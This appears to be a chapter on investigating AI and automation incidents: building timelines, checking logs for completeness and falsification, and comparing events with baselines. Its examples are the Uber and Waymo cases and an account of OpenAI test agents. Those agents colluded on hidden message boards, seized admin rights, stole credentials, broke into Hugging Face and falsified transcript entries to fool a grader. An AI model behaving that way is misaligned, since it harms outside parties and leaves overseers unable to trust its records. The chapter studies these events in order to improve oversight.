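The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) drew on many more sources. Investigators had the driving software's log, recordings from cameras facing the road and the operator, the log of a tablet the operator used to interact with the system, data from Volvo's control modules, and records from video-streaming companies. At their request, Uber also provided a playback of the sensor data. The investigators timed events in seconds before the impact, a good reference point because the cameras and the car's systems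 all captured it. The table summarizes their account of how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
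| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore treated her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane, while she was walking towards the car's path. The car's sensors had been detecting her for 4.4 seconds when the software predicted a collision.

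At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. During the delay, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding set limits on braking. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

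The woman appears in the forward-facing videos only about 2 seconds before impact, but according to the log, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The videos do not show how the software classified her or why it did not brake. They also made the road look darker than it was. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague at the edge of the road when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. Investigators calculated that the operator would have had a clear line of sight throughout the last 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

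The records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her streaming account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. The camera facing her showed her looking down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the investigators needed the streaming records to link her gaze to the show.

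Investigators checked some of Uber's data against Volvo's modules, and the two sources agreed where both covered the same movements of the car. But Uber had designed the car so that Volvo's collision-avoidance systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, and the module that would have logged those systems' activity had recorded nothing about them. The Volvo data could therefore confirm how the car moved, but not how Uber's software had classified the woman. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report on the crash, also lists an Uber executive and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that examined the automation. Their expertise was useful, but the most revealing part of the timeline depended on data from Uber, the company under investigation.

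The published times changed during the investigation. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The final report gives 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. In a note to the final report's table, the NTSB says a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had started its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

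The final report has separate chapters for facts and analysis. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

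The log of the last few seconds could not have established most of this. Interviews and company records showed that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017 and seldom reviewed its recordings of operators.

Volvo and Uber each ran simulations to see what might have prevented the crash. Volvo varied the woman's speed and direction in 20 ways and found that its emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber found that a later version of its software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. These results are weaker evidence than the log because each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

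### A robotaxi and a school bus

In a more recent NTSB case, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, another vehicle passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and that nobody crashed.

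Someone with only a video of the street would see the car stop and then move off, and might conclude that the driving software had stopped recognising the bus. The remote assistance messages show that a human worker gave the car a wrong answer after it stopped and before it moved off. To explain that answer, investigators would have to add a row for the worker to the timeline, showing which images reached the worker's screen and when. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the full investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

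The order of events over several months also matters in this case. Waymo said that in November 2025 it finished installing a software fix for how its cars behaved around school buses. On 9 November 2026, US road safety regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after the installation, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The January incident came after the fix, and a change to the driving software alone may not prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer.

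## Checking that the record is complete and true

Even a timeline with every entry in the right order can mislead, because the logs behind it may have gaps, wrong times or false entries. Investigators therefore check three properties of a record before they rely on it. A record is complete if it includes all the activity that matters to the incident. Its times are accurate if they are close enough to the real ones to put events in order. It has integrity if no person or AI system has falsified an entry, when it was written or later.

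Investigators need separate tests for whether a log is complete, true and unaltered. A hash that they compute when they copy the log can prove that nobody has changed the copy since, but not that the original was complete or true.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented attempt to check all three properties is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, and why, when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

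The agents were being tested by their developer, OpenAI, rather than used by a deployer. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

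Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The table combines the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
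| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the service down, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and share them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
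| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own tests |

The methods also apply to deployed systems because a deployer's agent leaves the same kinds of record: transcripts, tool calls, and entries in the logs of other companies' services. Those records can be incomplete, mistimed or false whether the agent was serving customers or taking a test. The case was less typical in that the investigators could read the agents' full chain of thought, which a provider may withhold from a deployer. The agents also had an unusual reason to falsify their transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them.

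Hugging Face, the target of the attack, also investigated it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, four days before OpenAI told the company whose agents they were. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later account of how it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service. Hugging Face matched these actions with its own platform's logs. An action that appears in both sets of logs has strong support, since two separate systems recorded it.

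### Measuring what is missing

Investigators can't tell how many records are missing from the number they have recovered. Hugging Face recovered records of 17,600 actions, but the total number of actions could be a little higher or much higher.

Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty with the transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 80 and then about 200 more. Its staff had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents had exploited. Such a search would miss an agent that had helped the attack in a way nobody had thought to look for.

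The investigators used the message board to measure the gap. The package service stored the board's messages separately from the transcripts, and OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the whole board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators drew messages at random from this copy and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The share they found estimates how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

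This works because the sample comes from a record independent of the one being tested. If OpenAI had failed to supply an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would still have been on the board. Some of them would probably have turned up in the sample, and the investigators would have counted them as missing from the transcripts. A sample drawn from the transcripts could not have exposed the gap, because it would have contained only actions the investigators already had on record.

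In the first test, 15 of 100 random messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those 15 in their set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because the search sometimes missed a match, the true figure was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

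Without the missing 70%, the investigators had mistaken a recurring word on the board for the name of a phase in a joint project. They learned from the fuller set that it was usually the name of a single agent, which had issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym transcript of the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, that contained the board's name followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. An outsider can understand this rule and judge what it might miss. The final set, including the earlier transcripts and allowing for overlap, had about 1,300 transcripts.

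The investigators then drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent but not a particular action. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had small gaps. A transcript could lose its most recent entries when the agent's computing environment restarted, and some transcripts broke off early. One stopped two hours before a message that the same agent had probably written.

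In a sample of 100, 93 successes give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, and 99 successes give one that starts slightly below 95%. The sample is good evidence that the final set was nearly complete, but the claim of "well over 95%" also depends on the selection rule, which was designed to catch every agent that had used the board.

The test measures only coverage of the board. Both the selection rule and the sample would have missed an agent that took part in the attack without using the board. Wijk and colleagues also found agents exchanging files through outside services and in other parts of the package service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the package service. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they had seen, but they did not check it carefully.

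Anthropic met the same problem when it reviewed its own security tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company went through more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations. According to SecurityWeek, the review had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while compiling material for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

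Comparing the 141,000 runs with an independent list, such as the bills for computing time, might have revealed the missing batch. Reading the runs more carefully would not have helped, because the batch was not among them. Deployers can make the same kind of comparison. For example, a shop could pick random payments from its bank statement and look for each one in its agent's transcripts.

### Estimating missing times

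The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators could still read one agent's actions in order, but they needed those times to compare agents with one another or with events at Hugging Face.

They obtained them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. An agent might have run a command that prints the date, for example, or received a web page stamped with the current time. Between two such moments, the investigators assumed that every step had taken equally long. This is linear interpolation. If the agent saw time t₁ at step n₁ and time t₂ at step n₂, the estimated time of a step n between them is

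t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120. Step 105 is a quarter of the way along, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. The estimate is accurate if the steps took about equally long. If step 101 was a slow command that ran for eight minutes, the agent reached step 105 at about 14:08, and the estimate is almost six minutes too early.

To test the method, the investigators removed each of about 139,000 known times in turn, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the recorded time. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

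These results overstate the method's accuracy. The test could use only those known times that had another known time on each side, and known times tend to cluster. An agent that makes ten web requests in a row may see the clock ten times in two minutes. If the investigators remove one of those times, they can estimate it closely from the others. Actions in the long stretches where an agent saw no clock are much harder to date, and the test rarely samples them. The test also does not measure errors at the start and end of a transcript, where the investigators had to extrapolate from known times on one side or use the rough start and end times.

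A smaller check partly avoids this bias. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. In ten of them the agent had seen a clock, and those times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between clock readings, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Ten actions is a small sample, but a few minutes is a safer margin of error to assume for an ordinary action than 12 seconds. Wijk and colleagues expect most of the errors in relevant places to be fairly small and a few estimates to be off by hours.

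OpenAI's report lists exact times for many events, which allows a rough comparison. All times are in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find the exposed credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

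The figures agree well, although the two accounts are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the companies' timelines, and OpenAI drew on the Wijk investigation for its own report.

An error of a few minutes in the recorded times hardly matters to the course of an attack that lasted days, but it matters more when investigators want to know which of two agents did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a transcript entry before the agent whose method the others copied, but Wijk and colleagues warn that inaccurate times might explain the apparent order. One falsification even appeared to predate the message board, and they concluded that this was probably a mistake. Where one agent answered another's message, investigators can use Lamport's rules to establish the order without a clock.

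### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified, so that the recorded action or result differed from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they cannot rule it out, because successful tampering is hard to see and their search had already missed some of the simple cases. The true share is therefore probably somewhat above 7%.

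The agents did this because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was about the automated scorer, not human readers. That is a little reassuring about their aims, but a false entry still misleads anyone who relies on it.

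OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding, even though the 96 transcripts came from OpenAI. It acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed the same cases. Neither report settles this, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

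The usual protection is to keep records where the AI system cannot reach them, and the case supports this practice. Agents often edited or deleted logs inside their own working environment, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, which a separate mechanism had written. The investigators found no instance of an agent changing an earlier entry in those transcripts, though several agents had that goal. A deployer can apply the same principle by immediately sending each log entry to storage that the agent's account has no permission to change.

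Separate storage protects an entry only after it arrives, so it will also preserve an entry that was false from the start. To detect such an entry, investigators need a second record from a system outside the agent's control, such as a bank's record of a payment. Hugging Face's platform logs could serve the same purpose for actions that reached its servers.

The message board was less well protected than the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. However, by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had regained administrator rights over the service that hosted it. A deleted message cannot turn up in the coverage test's random sample, so if agents with missing transcripts had also deleted their messages, the final set would have looked more complete than it was. The investigators thought this unlikely, since the agents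 had little reason to delete messages.

The name on a message does not prove who wrote it. On 13 July an agent admitted to the others that it had accidentally impersonated one of them. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The investigators established who wrote a message by finding the act of writing it in a transcript, which is much stronger evidence than a name.

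### AI models as analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed other agents. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and filled well over a thousand pages.

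They searched the full set of transcripts for twelve types of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert them. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained the context and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up what they found.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It accounted for about 5% of the agents, and an internal research model accounted for the rest. The investigators were therefore using GPT-5.6 Sol to study misconduct that involved other copies of the same model.

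The investigators found several errors. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which were found only in follow-up work during the third visit. A model that sorted messages by topic was so bad at telling attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the investigators merged the two categories.

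Errors of judgement were harder to catch. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the write-up, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that their report may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may make the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

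They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They noticed no specific case, but are not confident that they would have. Spot checks were of limited help because a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a great deal of context, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

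Some findings depend much more than others on the model's judgement. A traced message is fairly reliable, because a person can compare the text on the board with the action in the transcript. The share of agents that were interested in tampering with their transcripts is much less certain. The estimate was 20% or more in a strict search, but around 50% in earlier searches that used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Investigators who report such a figure should give the definition the model applied and, if possible, have people label a random sample of the same material for comparison.

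Hugging Face also used AI, but not OpenAI's. According to the account Schneier quotes, the company used open-weights models, chiefly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the files the agents had encrypted. There is no obvious reason to expect a model to protect attackers that are not copies of it. The work was also easier to check, because a file usually makes sense only if it has been deciphered correctly.

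### Different records, different motives

The records investigators use can also affect what they conclude about an agent's aims. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online, and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were instead trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

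This conclusion rests on the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An analysis agent judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents had several motives, and the analysis agent found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 and in solutions or transcripts in 89. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

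The agents' earlier actions support this reading. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the final answer ExploitGym asked for, but they held it back because they expected the scorer to reject an answer they had not earned in the intended way. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to them, although a worked solution might have helped them make a false success look genuine.

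The agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. Hugging Face's logs would have recorded the same download whether an agent was looking for answers or for clues about scoring. Investigators need the transcripts to tell these motives apart, and must then allow for the weaknesses of chain of thought as evidence.

### Access and independence

Outside investigators can examine only what the company lets them see. OpenAI limited this inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

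These exclusions cover some of the most important facts in the case. OpenAI disclosed in its report that agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and that staff who investigated an alert on 27 June advised that the test did not need to stop. An accident investigator would want to ask whether that decision was reasonable at the time. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to do so, so the public has only OpenAI's account.

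Within the agreed scope, the investigators spoke at length with nine researchers and received transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that had led the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. Outsiders have a stronger case for requesting more records when they can measure how much is missing. Here, the coverage test showed that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. After the investigators reported this, OpenAI confirmed the result and invited them back to work with a fuller set.

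OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. Their private version contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone as well as its facts. The investigators state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot verify that statement, but it is more informative than no statement. METR accepted no payment for the work.

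To their credit, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that another pressure influenced their judgement while they were drafting and editing. They knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They stand by their substantive claims, but voluntary investigations are open to this pressure because a company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate with the next. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about that.

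Anthropic accepted broader terms than OpenAI did when it engaged METR to investigate the break-ins during its own tests, an inquiry announced in September 2026. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for similar unreported behaviour. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover such a search. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

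## The baseline against which events are compared

Once investigators trust the timeline, they compare it with a baseline, an account of what should have happened or what would normally have happened. A departure is a difference between the timeline and the baseline. Whether an event is a departure can depend on which kind of baseline they use. If a shop's agent often skips a required approval, skipping it again departs from the shop's rules but not from the agent's usual behaviour.

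Accident investigators have worked with both meanings for decades. In *Accident/Incident Investigation Manual*, written for the US federal energy research agency of the time, Johnson (1975) defined an occurrence as any deviation from "planned or expected" behaviour that mattered for safety, health or the environment. His charts compared what happened with what should have happened, as specified in codes, standards, safety reports and the organisation's procedures.

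### Change analysis

Investigators call the comparison of events with a baseline "change analysis". The idea comes from Charles Kepner and Benjamin Tregoe, who taught managers a method for solving problems at work. Kepner-Tregoe's *Problem Analysis* (2021), a chapter from the consultancy they founded, treats a problem as a gap, with an unknown cause, between how something should perform and how it does. If performance used to be good enough and no longer is, something has changed. To find the change, the investigator describes what the problem is, where and when it occurs, and how large it is, and for each answer looks for the closest case in which the problem could have occurred but did not.

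The chapter's example is a food plant with five oil filters, one of which began to leak. Staff blamed vibration and then new maintenance workers. A mechanic replaced the gasket with an identical one, so the leak continued and the gasket seemed not to be the cause. Days later someone noticed that the gasket had square corners, while those on the other four filters were rounded. The square-cornered gaskets came from a new, cheaper supplier, and staff had first fitted one the evening before anyone saw the leak. An investigator could have identified the gasket as the cause by comparing the filter with the other four or with itself a day earlier. However, Kepner-Tregoe worked through the case only after staff had found the cause by accident. The example illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence for the company's claim that the method would have found the cause within hours.

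The problem statement should also describe something that has not yet been explained. An analyst using Kepner-Tregoe would not start from "oil on the floor", because the leaking filter already explains the oil. In the invented refund case, "the shop lost €1,840" is a poor starting point because the duplicate refund already explains the loss. "The agent paid a refund that the shop had already paid" is better because its cause is still unknown.

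The US Department of Energy includes change analysis in its handbook for accident investigators, *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012). Its newer standard, *Causal Analysis* (2024), describes the technique in steps that come down to four:

1. Describe the accident situation.
2. Describe a comparable situation without an accident.
3. Compare the two and list the differences.
4. Assess the effect of each difference on the accident.

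The investigators then add the results to their chart of events and causes. To make the list thorough, they ask what was different, when, where, who was involved and how managers controlled the work. The department's glossary entry, *Change Analysis* (2006), tells them to consider every change, including those that seem trivial at first.

The standard's worked example concerns a worker who hit a 13,200-volt cable with a jackhammer. In the accident situation, an environmental group had taken charge of the project, nobody had carried out the design and safety reviews, and the drawings were out of date. In the comparison situation, qualified groups ran the project, the reviews took place and engineers kept the drawings current. The standard assesses each difference separately, but showing what a difference did is much harder than listing it, and some of the assessments only restate the difference.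 For example, it gives the effect of putting the environmental group in charge as "lack of oversight on project".

The example also leaves the source of its baseline unclear. The Department of Energy lets investigators use either an earlier situation or an ideal one, and the comparison column describes how projects are supposed to run. If earlier projects had also skipped the reviews, only a comparison with the ideal would reveal the missing reviews.

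According to *Appendix E Change Analysis*, part of an older guideline from the department, investigators using change analysis can also miss gradual change, as well as a recent change that combines with one made years earlier. The guideline describes the technique as adequate for fairly simple problems but generally not thorough enough for complex ones. Change analysis also requires an earlier period of normal operation for comparison. Kepner-Tregoe uses the term "Day One Deviation" for equipment that has performed badly since it was installed. There is no change to find in such equipment, so the investigator has to look for a condition that was never met.

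Finding a change before a failure does not establish that the change caused it, because something has usually changed before an uneventful day as well. O'Reilly's *Change Analysis*, a chapter from a textbook on system safety, claims that change is almost always a causal factor in accidents, but Johnson warned that a change is only one element in a sequence of causal factors.

### Five baselines for an AI system

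The most obvious baseline for an AI system is a written rule or specification. Investigators can use it to identify breaches however common they have become, and anyone can check the finding against the text. For example, paying €1,840 without approval breaches version 7 of the shop's refund policy. But a rule covers only what its writers thought of. If the policy doesn't mention the age of order records, an investigator who relied on it would miss the record that was 26 hours old. The specification may even be the problem. The one-second braking delay before the Tempe crash was part of Uber's design, so comparing events with that design would not identify the delay as a departure.

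Investigators can also compare the system's behavior before and after a change. This works best when failures begin suddenly, as they did with GPT-4o, but it misses faults that were always there. If every earlier version of Uber's software had also failed to allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, comparing versions would not have revealed the fault.

Comparing the failed run with similar successful runs can show what was unusual about it, including things nobody had written a rule about. But investigators will miss any mistake that the agent makes routinely, because it will look normal. "Successful" also tends to mean only that nobody noticed a failure. If the reference runs include other double refunds that the shop has not discovered, those runs contaminate the baseline.

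Investigators can also get a baseline from replay, which means running the system again from the logged inputs. Repeated runs on the same input show how much the agent's behaviour varies. If the agent pays in 2 of 50 repeats, the payment was an unlikely result of that input. If it pays in 48, the payment was the normal result, and the investigators should look at the input, the model and the surrounding software. They cannot learn anything about the parts they hold fixed. For example, if every repeat receives version 6 of the policy because the log contains it, retrieving that version will look normal.

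Finally, investigators can compare the agent's actions with what a competent person would have done. The National Transportation Safety Board compared the operator in the Tempe crash with an attentive one. A competent refund clerk might have noticed the age of the order record and checked the payment history, even if no rule required it and the agent had never done it. But clerks differ, and investigators who know how a case ended tend to think that the right action was obvious. They can reduce this bias by giving the case to several clerks who don't know the outcome and who see only what the agent could see.

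Some automated methods have a language model write the rules instead. All of these baselines are harder to apply to a learned system, because nobody has fully stated how it is supposed to behave.

### The same event under different baselines

The refund agent paid €1,840 without seeking approval. The table shows how this one event looks under different baselines.

| Baseline | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
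| Policy version 7 | Departure | Refunds above €200 need approval |
| Policy version 6 | Normal | The agent may pay up to €2,000 without approval |
| The same agent two months earlier | Normal | Version 6 was in force |
| Earlier claims handled under version 7 | Departure | The agent nearly always sought approval |
| Repeated runs with version 6 in the input | Depends on the repeats | Normal if most of them also skip approval |
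| A competent clerk | Depends on what the clerk knows | A clerk who had seen only version 6 might also have paid |

The payment broke the policy that should have been in force but complied with the one the agent had retrieved. This suggests that the investigators should look closely at the policy store before they conclude that the agent ignores its instructions. The finding that "the agent behaved abnormally" is also incomplete unless the investigators state which baseline they used, since a different baseline could reverse the result.

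### Departures as improbable events

The Department of Energy gives an example of the kind of question that change analysis should answer: why would a system that worked correctly 99 times fail on the 100th? With enough earlier runs, investigators can put numbers on the comparison. In statistical terms, a departure is an event with a low value of

P(event | comparable normal runs)

The baseline for an event is its probability in a run drawn from the reference distribution, the range of behaviour in comparable normal runs. If the event occurred in k of n such runs, the simplest estimate is k/n. Investigators also have to choose a threshold, such as 5%, and treat events with probabilities at or below it as departures from normal behaviour.

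Investigators need to describe the event at a sensible level of detail, and they should settle the description before they look at the failed run. Otherwise they can make almost anything look rare by adding details. For example, no earlier run contained a payment of €1,840 to this customer at 10:01:55, but that is true of almost any payment described so exactly. "The agent paid more than €200 without seeking approval" is broad enough to count across earlier runs.

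Normal runs contain some rare events. If investigators check 20 unrelated features of a normal run, each of which is unusual 5% of the time, the chance of finding at least one unusual feature is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 features, it is more than 99%. An unusual feature in a failed run is therefore not surprising by itself, though it is a reason to look further.

### Four departures in the refund case

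In the invented case, the investigators collect 400 claims above €200 that the agent handled under version 7 of the policy in the month before the failure. They choose a threshold of 5% and find four departures in the failed run. Three concern the order record, the policy and the missing approval. The fourth is an unusually long reply that the agent sent to the customer after the payment.

| Event in the failed run | Earlier claims with the same event | Rate | Plausible range, with 95% confidence |
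|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved policy version 6 | 0 of 400 | 0% | Below about 0.75% |
| Agent sent an unusually long reply | 4 of 400 | 1% | About 0.3% to 2.5% |
| Agent did not seek approval | 8 of 400 | 2% | About 1% to 4% |
| Agent used an order record over 24 hours old | 20 of 400 | 5% | About 3% to 8% |

The ranges for the long reply and the missing approval overlap a good deal, so 400 claims are too few to establish which is rarer. With a threshold of 2%, the old order record would no longer count as a departure, although it may still have contributed to the failure.

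An event that never occurred in 400 claims could still have a small probability. The upper limit of 0.75% comes from the rule of three. If an event has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 400, this gives 3/400, or 0.75%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5%.

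The assumption that the claims are independent is doubtful, because an overnight mistake like the one that restored version 6 would affect every claim until somebody corrected it. The 400 claims came from only about 30 nights, so n is closer to 30 when estimating how often the store goes wrong overnight, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10%. The investigators can say that the agent rarely received the old policy, but they have much less evidence that the overnight process is reliable.

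The departures may also depend on one another, so it is meaningless to multiply the four rates, with 0.75% for the policy, and conclude that a run like this should occur less than once in 13 million claims. An agent that has retrieved version 6 has no instruction to seek approval for €1,840, so the second departure may follow almost automatically from the first. In the eight earlier claims without approval, the agent had version 7 and skipped the approval anyway, so those cases need a different explanation.

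These rates measure only how unusual each event was. Investigators have to judge separately which event mattered most, because it may not be the rarest.

### Choosing comparable runs

If the investigators had compared the failed run with claims from two months earlier, when version 6 was in force, retrieving that version and paying €1,840 without approval would both have looked routine. Both sets of claims are valid baselines. The older set helps to show whether the agent was behaving as it used to under version 6, while the newer set shows how the failed run differed from current practice.

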